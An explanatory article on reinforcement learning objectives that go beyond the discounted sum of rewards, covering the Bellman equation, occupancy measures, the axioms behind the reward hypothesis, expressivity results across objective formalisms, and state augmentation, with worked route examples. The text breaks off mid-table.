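# Reinforcement learning objectives beyond the discounted sum of rewards: what they can express, how to train on them and how to choose

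## What does the standard objective assume?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Engineers use it for games, driving, stock trading and training language models. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's goal is nearly always to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal can be expressed in this form.

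Many goals don't look like a discounted sum of rewards. A chemist screening molecules wants one excellent compound and cares little about the average candidate. The designer of a self-driving car worries about the worst moment of a journey. An algorithm can sometimes train on such goals directly, but most standard algorithms rely on the sum in ways that are easy to miss.

### States, rewards and returns

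The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, so it has the form R(s, a, s′).

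A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks actions. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One run of the policy produces a list of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return G is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The standard objective, J(π) = E[G], is the average return over all the runs that the policy might produce. It is an additive objective, meaning the expected value of a sum of Markov rewards, with or without discounting.

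Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a run never ends and encourages the agent to collect rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each next step. In a task of known, fixed length, γ can be 1.

A small example will serve throughout. An agent must choose one of three routes, each three steps long, and there is no discounting.

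| Route | Rewards | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | **4** | 4 |
| B | 1, 1, 11 | **13** | 1 | 11 |
| C | 0, 12, 0 | 12 | 0 | **12** |

B has the highest sum, A the highest minimum and C the highest maximum. The rewards are the same in every column, and only the aggregation function, which turns the list of rewards in a run into one number, differs. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar toy environment in which different paths are best under the sum, the mean and the maximum. The discount factor is also part of the goal. At γ = 0.9 the three discounted sums are 10.84, 10.81 and 10.80, so A narrowly wins instead of B.

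### The Bellman equation

The discounted sum has a useful property: it contains a smaller copy of itself. Let Gₜ be the return from step t onwards. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.

Now define the value of a state, V(s), as the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π. Take the expectation of both sides. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the right-hand side splits into the expected immediate reward and γ times the expected return from the next step. By the Markov property, an agent that has reached s′ can expect V(s′) from there on, whatever happened earlier. The result is the Bellman equation:

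V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Tang and colleagues reach the same equation by joining two recursive procedures, one that generates the rewards and one that adds them up, and their method also yields Bellman-style equations for some other aggregation functions. For the best achievable values, V\*, the agent takes the best action at each state instead of the policy's usual one:

V\*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV\*(s′)].

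The calculation for route B starts at the last step and works backwards. The last step is worth 11, the last two together are worth 12, and the whole route is worth 13. The agent compares the three route values at the start, which are 12, 13 and 12, and takes B.

The first benefit of additivity is that a single number per state can summarize all future rewards. If the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, a computer can find the best values by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the second equation to every state. Murphy notes that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ (for γ below 1).

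With an additive objective, the agent also needs no memory, because any finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Suppose that routes B and C meet after two steps at a junction, where the agent can take a certain 9 or flip a fair coin for 0 or 16. Under the sum, the agent should take the 9, because the flip averages 8. It has already collected 2 along B or 12 along C, but that amount is added to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Under the maximum, the right choice depends on the route. The best reward along B is 1, so the 9 gives a final maximum of 9 and the flip gives 8.5 on average. The best reward along C is 12, so the 9 leaves the maximum at 12 and the flip raises it to 14 on average. The state as written does not record the route, so the agent needs memory to choose correctly.

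The third gain matters most in practice, because designers seldom know the transition probabilities. An agent can learn values from single steps, without waiting for a run to finish. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it adjusts its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is a small learning rate. The bracket is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on this one step, and the update closes part of it. This is temporal difference learning. The alternative is to play each run to the end and average the returns, which is slower and, since every return adds up many random rewards, much noisier.

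### The policy gradient

Other methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network with parameters θ, and a policy gradient method changes θ in the direction that raises J. Murphy's derivation starts from the whole run:

∇J(θ) = E[G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

To apply this formula, we sample some runs and make the actions in each run more likely in proportion to the run's return. G does not have to be a sum, because the derivation treats a run's score as a single number. It could equally be the largest reward in the run.

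Additivity comes in at the next step, when the designer wants less noise. Multiplying out the formula gives one product for every pair of an action and a reward. The reward at step 2 cannot depend on the action at step 5, so the product for that pair averages to zero and can go. What remains credits each action only with the rewards that follow it:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

The estimate is now less noisy. Actor-critic methods replace Gₜ with an estimate from a learned value function, which lets them update the policy after every step. If the objective is no longer a sum, a method that scores whole runs can switch to the new score with almost no changes, but a method that learns state values can no longer use the equation it relies on.

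### Four places for a non-linear step

An additive objective only adds up the rewards within each run and averages the totals across runs. A designer who wants something else has to add a non-linear step to that calculation or define the objective over several runs at once.

| Where the step sits | Form | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Over the rewards within a run | E[agg(r₀, r₁, …)] | The best single result in the run |
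| Over a run's total | E[f(G)] | The chance that the total reaches a target |
| Over averages across runs | f(E[G]) | An average total that reaches a target |
| Over several attempts at one task | E[h(G¹, …, Gᵏ)] | At least one success in eight attempts |

Here agg is an aggregation function, f is any non-linear function of one number, and h combines the scores of k attempts.

The table omits non-linear functions of a single step's reward because they don't change the form of the objective. If u is such a function, u(r) is another Markov reward, and the agent can sum it as usual. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash. The designer applies the steep curve to each impact separately and sums the results.

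The first two rows of the table differ little in theory. Subramani and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of reward, discount factor and f can turn any score for whole runs into the form E[f(G)]. They choose rewards so that no two runs have the same return. The return then identifies the run, and f can map it to whatever score the designer wants. Such an f may be very irregular and impractical to train on, so the table sorts objectives by how a designer would naturally write them, which also determines how hard they are to optimise.

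The last row covers pass@k and max@k, two measures that are common in work on language models. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and max@k is the expected best score among k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. It therefore ranks policies in the same order as p on a single task, but when averaged over many tasks it can reverse the ranking given by the average p. For example, one policy might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first policy scores higher, at 50% against 30%. With eight attempts, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 94%.

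### Inner and outer objectives

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. An inner non-linear objective, E[f(G)], applies f to each run's return and then averages the results. An outer non-linear objective, f(E[G]), averages the returns and then applies f. The order makes no difference if f is linear, but it can make a large difference otherwise.

Suppose a policy's return is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Let f be 1 if the return is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The average return is 5, so the outer value is 1. Only half of the runs return at least 5, so the inner value is 0.5.

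The inner and outer objectives can also disagree about which policy is better. Compare the coin flip with a second policy whose return is 6 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average is 4.8, just under the bar, so its outer value is 0, which is lower than the coin flip's. But its inner value is 0.8, which is higher. Some outer objectives have no inner counterpart. Subramani and colleagues describe a designer who wants a certain run to happen with a probability of at least one half and does not care about anything beyond that. If a score for single runs favours this run, raising its probability always raises the expected score, so the agent would make the run as likely as possible.

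Which order is right depends on whether those affected care about a single outcome or the average over many. Mertens and colleagues contrast a patient, who undergoes a treatment once and cares about that outcome, with a company that edits so many videos on its servers each day that only average power use and delay matter. The inner form suits the patient, and the outer form suits the company. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives designers the same rule. Both papers belong to the literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each step gives several rewards and f combines their totals. That literature calls the inner form "expected scalarised returns" and the outer form "scalarised expected returns".

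Mertens and colleagues also tried the two forms on a made-up scheduling problem. Three employees share three tasks that expose them to toxic substances, and each run lasts a 30-day month. Both agents trained on the same S-shaped function of the monthly dose, centred on a limit of 400. The inner agent rotated the staff so that everyone's dose stayed near the limit. The outer agent rotated the two more experienced employees to keep them under the limit and left the least experienced one with the heaviest exposure. The agents used different learning algorithms, and each experiment had only three random seeds, so the objective may not explain all of the difference.

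The same paper describes a harm that builds up over about three monthly runs, which is too long for one run to capture and too short for a long-term average. It proposes considering the summed doses of three runs together. That would belong in the fourth row of the table, with runs in place of attempts.

The plain Bellman equation does not hold for the inner form. The derivation above split a return into an immediate reward and a remainder, and *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that a non-linear function does not distribute over that sum. With the test "at least 5", rewards of 3 and 2 pass together, though each fails alone. An agent that has 3 and needs 2 more is therefore in a different position from one that needs 5, even if both are in the same state.

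### The occupancy measure

For the outer form it helps to describe a policy by what it does on average. The occupancy measure m of a policy lists, for every transition, the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it:

m(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′).

Write out the expected return in full and group its terms by transition instead of by time. Each transition contributes its reward multiplied by its expected discounted count, so

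J(π) = Σ R(s, a, s′) · m(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all transitions. The reward works like a price list and the occupancy measure like a list of quantities. An additive objective is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. An agent that takes route A in half of its runs and route B in the other half makes each of the six transitions 0.5 times on average, and its expected return is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 13 = 12.5.

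*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the measure that counts state-action pairs and rescales the counts to add up to 1. The paper also shows how to recover the policy from the measure by dividing the count for each action in a state by the total count for that state.

Linearity gives a second, geometric reason why an additive objective never needs a random policy. In a finite environment, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this polytope is the smallest convex shape containing the points for the deterministic policies, so each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. An additive objective is linear on the polytope, so it reaches its maximum at some corner. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, a type of problem with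 well-understood solution methods.

A Markov reward can fail to express a goal about variety. Suppose a designer wants the agent to spread its visits evenly over routes A, B and C. A deterministic policy takes only one of them, and the best policy picks each with probability one third. No Markov reward can single out that policy, because whatever rewards the routes give, some fixed route does at least as well as the mixture. Zahavy and colleagues give the general version of this argument, with entropy as the measure of spread. The goal is a non-linear function of the occupancy measure, whose entries are averages across runs, so it belongs in the third row of the table alongside f(E[G]). Milosevic and Scherf (2025) write in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that dynamic programming, the step-by-step method built on the Bellman equation, no longer applies to such functions.

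## Which goals can an additive reward not express?

No Markov reward can single out the goal of splitting visits evenly over routes A, B and C. This seems to contradict Sutton's reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. The hypothesis doesn't define "goal" or "think of" precisely, so researchers had to define them before they could prove anything.

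### What counts as expressing a goal

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. Rewards get their meaning from how their sum ranks policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking.

An easy test is whether the reward makes the designer's preferred policy the best one. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can pass this test for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, for instance by giving a reward of 1 when the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. They prefer a harder test, in which the reward must rank every pair of policies as the designer does. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank correctly the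 imperfect policies that training does find. Subramani and colleagues use the harder test for the same reason.

### The five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the reward hypothesis precise. A history is a finite list of observations and actions, and a lottery is a probability distribution over histories. A goal is a set of preferences between lotteries. A ≽ B means the designer likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means the designer is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B draws from A with probability p and from B otherwise, and t·A is A with the transition t added to the start of each history. The designer prefers one policy to another if, for every history length above some threshold, they prefer the lottery that the first policy produces.

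A Markov reward can express such a goal only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The designer can compare any two lotteries | Weighing values that have no common measure |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences never run in a circle | Following a majority whose votes run in a circle |
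| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing both options with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged | Keeping an average within a limit |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle | Avoiding an outcome at any cost |
| Temporal γ-indifference | [t·A + γ(t)B] / (1 + γ(t)) ~ [t·B + γ(t)A] / (1 + γ(t)) | A first step t multiplies the gap between A and B by γ(t) | Finding the best single result in a run |

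Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the designer's preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each history a number so that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Those four axioms are already enough to define rewards that add up to the utility of the whole history. The reward for a transition t after a history h is u(h·t) − u(h). But this reward depends on everything that happened before t, so computing it may require remembering the whole history.

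The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. Written with utilities, it becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single transition t. Then, for every history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This has the same form as the recursion for the return, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such functions r and γ exist, and have written the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their γ(t) can take a different value between 0 and 1 for each transition, so the theorem covers more objectives than a sum with one fixed discount factor. A constant value below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a constant 1 gives the plain total, and a 0 marks the end of an episode.

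### Goals that break an axiom

The best result in a run and the chance of reaching a target are both expected values of some function of the history, so they satisfy the first four axioms and can violate only the fifth. Because γ(t) is never negative, the fifth axiom lets a first step shrink or erase a preference but never reverse it. The maximum violates this at the earlier junction, where the certain 9 is better than the coin flip with no earlier reward, but the flip is better after a step with reward 12.

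Non-linear functions of an average usually break independence instead. The earlier designer, who wants a certain run to happen with a probability of at least one half, is indifferent between a lottery that guarantees the run and one that produces it half the time. If each lottery takes place only half the time, and the run cannot happen otherwise, the first gives the run a probability of 0.5 but the second gives it only 0.25, so the designer is no longer indifferent.

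A limit on an average has a similar effect. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest profit that keeps its average emissions within a quota. Plan A earns 1 and exactly meets the quota. Plan B earns 10 but exceeds it by 1, so the firm must choose A over B. Plan C earns 0 and stays 1 below the quota. If the firm uses C half the time, it averages a profit of 0.5 by using A for the other half, or 5 by using B. Both mixtures stay within the quota, so the firm now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems can break independence, and a second one to show that they can break continuity.

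Objectives over several attempts can also break independence. Under max@2, the expected best of two attempts, a coin flip between 0 and 9 scores 6.75 and beats a certain 6. If each attempt also has a one-half chance of yielding nothing, the preference reverses, because the flip scores 3.94 and the 6 scores 4.5.

Some goals break more than one axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus λ times the variance. For λ above 2, the best policy picks the opposite of the first draw, so that the total is always 1. A policy without memory cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and repair it by adding the first draw to the state. An additive reward can then express the best policy, but it still cannot express the full ranking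 of policies, because a variance penalty also breaks independence. A certain total of 1 beats a certain 0, so independence requires that a coin flip between the two also beat a certain 0. The coin flip scores 0.5 − λ/4, which is below 0 for λ above 2.

Completeness and transitivity concern where preferences come from more than the shape of an objective. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Happiness and justice may likewise lack a common measure, but a designer who writes a reward function has to rank them or call them equal.

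Cycles can arise when a designer pools the preferences of several people, even if each person's preferences are consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers three responses where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability two thirds. Three equal groups of people who rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 could produce this pattern. No single reward can match the pooled preferences, because all three differences in reward around the cycle would have to be positive, but they must add up to zero.

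Continuity fails if an outcome is infinitely bad. Under the Safety First axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), any chance of the bad outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. A finite penalty cannot express this, because a small enough probability makes the expected penalty smaller than any given benefit. The paper shows that the reward then needs two components. The agent compares policies by their probability of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty would still make the same policy best, but how large depends on the environment, and the penalty would not reproduce the whole ranking.

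### The exclusive-or task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a task so small that we can check its impossibility by hand. There are two states, each with the same two actions, and the designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state. In the simplest version, the agent visits state 1 and then state 2, whatever it does. Let xᵢ be the reward for action i in state 1 and yⱼ the reward for action j in state 2. A policy that takes i and then j has the value Vᵢⱼ = xᵢ + γyⱼ. Then

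V₁₂ + V₂₁ = x₁ + γy₂ + x₂ + γy₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward expresses the task.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom. The agent's action in state 1 can reverse the preference between actions in state 2. Including the first action in the state would solve the problem. A similar problem arises in a grid where the agent should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks exactly those four policies above all others.

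Whether an additive reward can express a goal sometimes depends on whether the acceptable policies must all be equally good or only better than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to take action 2 in both states. If the other three policies must tie for first place, the equation forces the fourth to tie with them. If they only have to beat the fourth, the designer can give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in both states.

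For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues provide a polynomial-time test. It computes the expected discounted visits of each acceptable policy and of each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. Since a policy's value is linear in the rewards, a linear program can then either find a reward that gives the acceptable policies higher value than the others or establish that none exists.

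The researchers also ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are common among random ones, but designers do not pick their goals at random. Another of their theorems, which matters more for practice, shows that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will work.

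### Several rewards and aversion to risk

A designer who cares about both speed and safety might give each its own reward and rank policies by some rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the average returns.

This is because the average return J of the single reward and the separate averages J₁, …, Jₖ are all linear in the occupancy measure. If we start from a policy that tries every action and shift its occupancy measure slightly without changing any of the separate averages, the old and new policies are equal under the designer's rule, so J must not change either. A linear function that stays constant whenever J₁, …, Jₖ do is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, so J must have this form.

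This excludes many natural ways to rank policies. Suppose three policies have average speed and safety scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the designer ranks them by the lower of their two scores. The third policy is best. But under a weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to 1, the third policy always gets 4, while one of the other two gets at least 5. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no single reward can reproduce the designer's rule. They prove the same for rules that follow a strict order of priority, count the targets met, or maximize one average while keeping another above a minimum.

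Their second theorem concerns risk. A cautious designer might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a concave function f of the payoff, which here would mean maximizing E[f(G)]. If γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have a return equal to f(G) for the exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic functions that economists use. This follows because Skalse and Abate show that, for such γ, if two rewards order all possible sequences of states and actions in the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

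The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. If each final state can be reached by only one path, a designer could put all of f(G) on the last step, but this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may fail in other environments.

The discount factor must also be fixed. Take undiscounted, non-negative rewards and the cautious utility u = 1 − e^(−αG), with α > 0. If the transition t pays r, then

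u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)u(h).

This is the form in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, with γ(t) = e^(−αr). A Markov reward can therefore express one kind of risk aversion, provided that the discount can vary between transitions.

Skalse and Abate also identify modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward from that list. But no single reward works in every environment unless the modal part of the task makes no difference.

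### Two goals with different discounts

Even the sum of two goals can be impossible to express with a single discount factor. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 at every step, and their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The combined weight of step t is 0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ, which is 2, 1.4 and 1.06 for the first three steps. The effective discount, the ratio of each weight to the one before, is 1.4/2 = 0.70 and then 1.06/1.4 = 0.757. It keeps rising towards 0.9, so no constant discount factor matches these weights.

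*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong. Each day an agent chooses between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
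| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires each goal, and the combination, to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Today's preferences about tomorrow must also match the preferences held tomorrow, and two options that are equally good for every goal must be equally good for the combination. These requirements and two technical conditions cannot all hold if the goals may have different discounts.

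The proof uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If two futures have equal value under goal 1 but differ by d under goal 2, their combined values differ by w₂d. Adding the same first step to both futures shrinks the gap under goal 2 to γ₂d, so the combined gap becomes w₂γ₂d. But the combined value has its own discount γ, so this gap must also equal γw₂d, which means γ = γ₂. Swapping the two goals gives γ = γ₁, and both equations can't hold if γ₁ and γ₂ differ.

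Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, Pitis multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. This requires one extra state variable per goal. But the first day's preferences then determine all later ones, and Pitis argues against this for agents that serve several generations. He proposes letting the influence of old preferences fade.

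### Seventeen ways to write an objective

A designer who finds Markov rewards too limited might look for a richer formalism, meaning a standard way of writing objectives. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms. For each ordered pair, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. Five practical formalisms are incomparable, since each can express a ranking that none of the other four can.

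| Formalism | Score of a policy | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted rewards plus a bonus based on the policy's action probabilities | Choose one action firmly instead of at random |
| Outer non-linear objective | f(E[G]) | Make a run happen with a probability of at least one half |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted rewards, which depend on a finite record of past events | Use each of three actions at least once |
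| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a logical formula about the run is true | Reach a certain state eventually, however long it takes |
| Limit average | Long-run average reward per step | Achieve the best steady rate, whatever happens at the start |

The proofs use small examples. The one showing that an outer objective cannot replace a reward machine has one state and three actions, and the agent should use all three. If the three actions have different rewards, some mixture of the lowest-reward and highest-reward actions has the same average reward as the middle one. Adding the middle action to that mixture gives a policy that uses all three actions and has the same average return as always taking the middle action. The outer objective f depends only on average return, so it gives both policies the same score. A similar argument covers the case of equal rewards.

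Unlike a discounted sum, the limit average is unaffected by rewards in any finite opening stretch. For example, an agent might leave state 1 by action A or B and then either stay in state 2 forever or keep returning to state 1. If it stays, it uses A or B at most once, so the choice affects the long-run average only if it keeps returning. A designer can therefore be indifferent between A and B when the agent stays but prefer A when it keeps returning. A discounted sum can't express both, because indifference when the agent stays requires A and B to have equal rewards, which rules out the preference for A.

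If a policy's score is its probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula, a tiny change in the policy can make the score jump. For example, a policy that heads for a target with a tiny probability at each step will eventually reach it with probability 1, while a policy that never heads for it has no chance. A discounted sum changes smoothly with the policy, so it cannot jump in this way. However, a formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment every deterministic policy scores either 0 or 1. Temporal logic therefore cannot put three such policies in strict order, which Markov rewards can often do.

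These results concern what a designer can write down, and Subramani and colleagues largely set aside whether an algorithm can optimise it. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general. Some proofs also assume capabilities that a real system lacks. For example, an arbitrary f may need to assign different values to returns that a computer would round to the same number. An outer objective over several rewards may need a separate reward for every conceivable transition, which means 400 rewards even with only 10 states and 4 actions.

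The comparison also covers only stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone. Two policies with memory can share an occupancy measure but produce different distributions over runs, so some of the equivalences would fail for them. The comparison also keeps the discount factor constant within each objective, whereas Bowling and colleagues let it vary.

### The dispute over scalar reward

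*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a broader claim than the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals we can express. It proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. The paper also addresses the hypothesis's narrower question, stating that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

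The theorems support the first item. The other two generally require a reward that depends on the past, or a state that records enough of it. Silver and his co-authors could accept this requirement, since an agent with enough memory can receive such a reward. The impossibility results mainly affect designers who keep the original states and a fixed discount.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents need a vector of rewards, one for each objective. They point out that a scalar is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors are more general. They also appeal to biology, since an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days, and its body has separate systems for pain and hunger. Although this is good evidence that evolution produced several reward signals, it is weak evidence that intelligence requires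 them. Vectors also have a drawback, which they note. In games between several agents, some solutions that always exist for scalar payoffs may not exist for vector payoffs.

The argument about changing goals is stronger because it does not depend on expressivity. An agent that receives a total reward of 5 cannot tell how much of it came from speed and how much from safety. If the designer later decides that safety should count double, that agent has to learn again, whereas an agent that has tracked the two rewards separately can adjust almost immediately.

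*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes to do without reward functions. It argues that no known method based on Bellman equations can decompose and solve a task as long as the video game Zelda from a sparse reward, and that the reward hypothesis is a barrier to progress. This objection is about computation and doesn't show that rewards can't express such goals, because a goal can be expressible and still be too hard to learn. *Three Dogmas* is more moderate. It accepts scalar reward as a useful language for goals, but recommends that designers learn what the five axioms exclude and stay open to other languages.

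### Are goals that break the axioms reasonable?

A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that a goal that breaks an axiom of rational choice is a bad goal. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from formalisms more expressive than a score for each whole run. Markov rewards would still fall short, because they cannot express some goals that whole-run scores can, such as the maximum and the chance of reaching a target.

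The case for continuity is fairly strong. Under Safety First, the agent would give up any amount of ordinary reward for the slightest gain in safety. A delivery robot that strictly followed this rule might never leave the depot. Few people treat risk this way, although a strict priority makes sense when many policies are equally safe. Transitivity is also hard to give up for a single agent. When a cycle in preferences comes from pooling many people's views, the designer has to decide how to resolve it before writing a reward.

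Independence is more controversial. *Three Dogmas* cites the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Independence forbids this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Some theorists regard the pattern as an error and others as a legitimate dislike of risk. Pitis adds that people often judge an outcome partly by what else could have happened, so it is unclear whether preferences between single runs should satisfy independence.

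For the delivery firm, the answer depends on what we count as an outcome. Independence applies to lotteries over single runs, but the firm makes thousands of deliveries a day and cares about their combined record. Over that many deliveries, its average emissions are nearly certain. If we treat the whole record as the outcome, the firm's preferences may satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The patient in the earlier example has no such record, so a limit on the average is much harder to justify in that case.

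The fifth axiom is the least convincing as a requirement of rationality. It is reasonable for a chemist to want one excellent molecule, or for a saver to need a certain sum by a certain date. Both can also be consistent over time if they remember what they have so far. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which preferences that depend on the full history still have a recursive form. One condition is that the decision maker always agrees with their future self once the next state is known. Under these conditions, the value of a state may still depend on the path that led to it.

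## Can a richer goal be rewritten as an ordinary reward?

When the goal is to maximize the largest single reward, the right choice at the earlier junction depends on the highest reward so far. If the state also records that reward, the agent can choose correctly and an ordinary reward can express the goal. This technique, called state augmentation, adds a summary of the past to the state so that a history-dependent goal becomes Markov.

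### Paying for each change in the score

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general recipe. Let f be the score that the designer wants to maximize, and write r̃ₜ for the original rewards. After each step, the agent receives the change in the score:

rₜ = f(r̃₀, …, r̃ₜ) − f(r̃₀, …, r̃ₜ₋₁),

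where the score before the first step counts as 0. In the sum of these payments, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final score remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. On route B, with rewards 1, 1 and 11, it works as follows for the maximum:

| Step | Original reward | Best reward before the step | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
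| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

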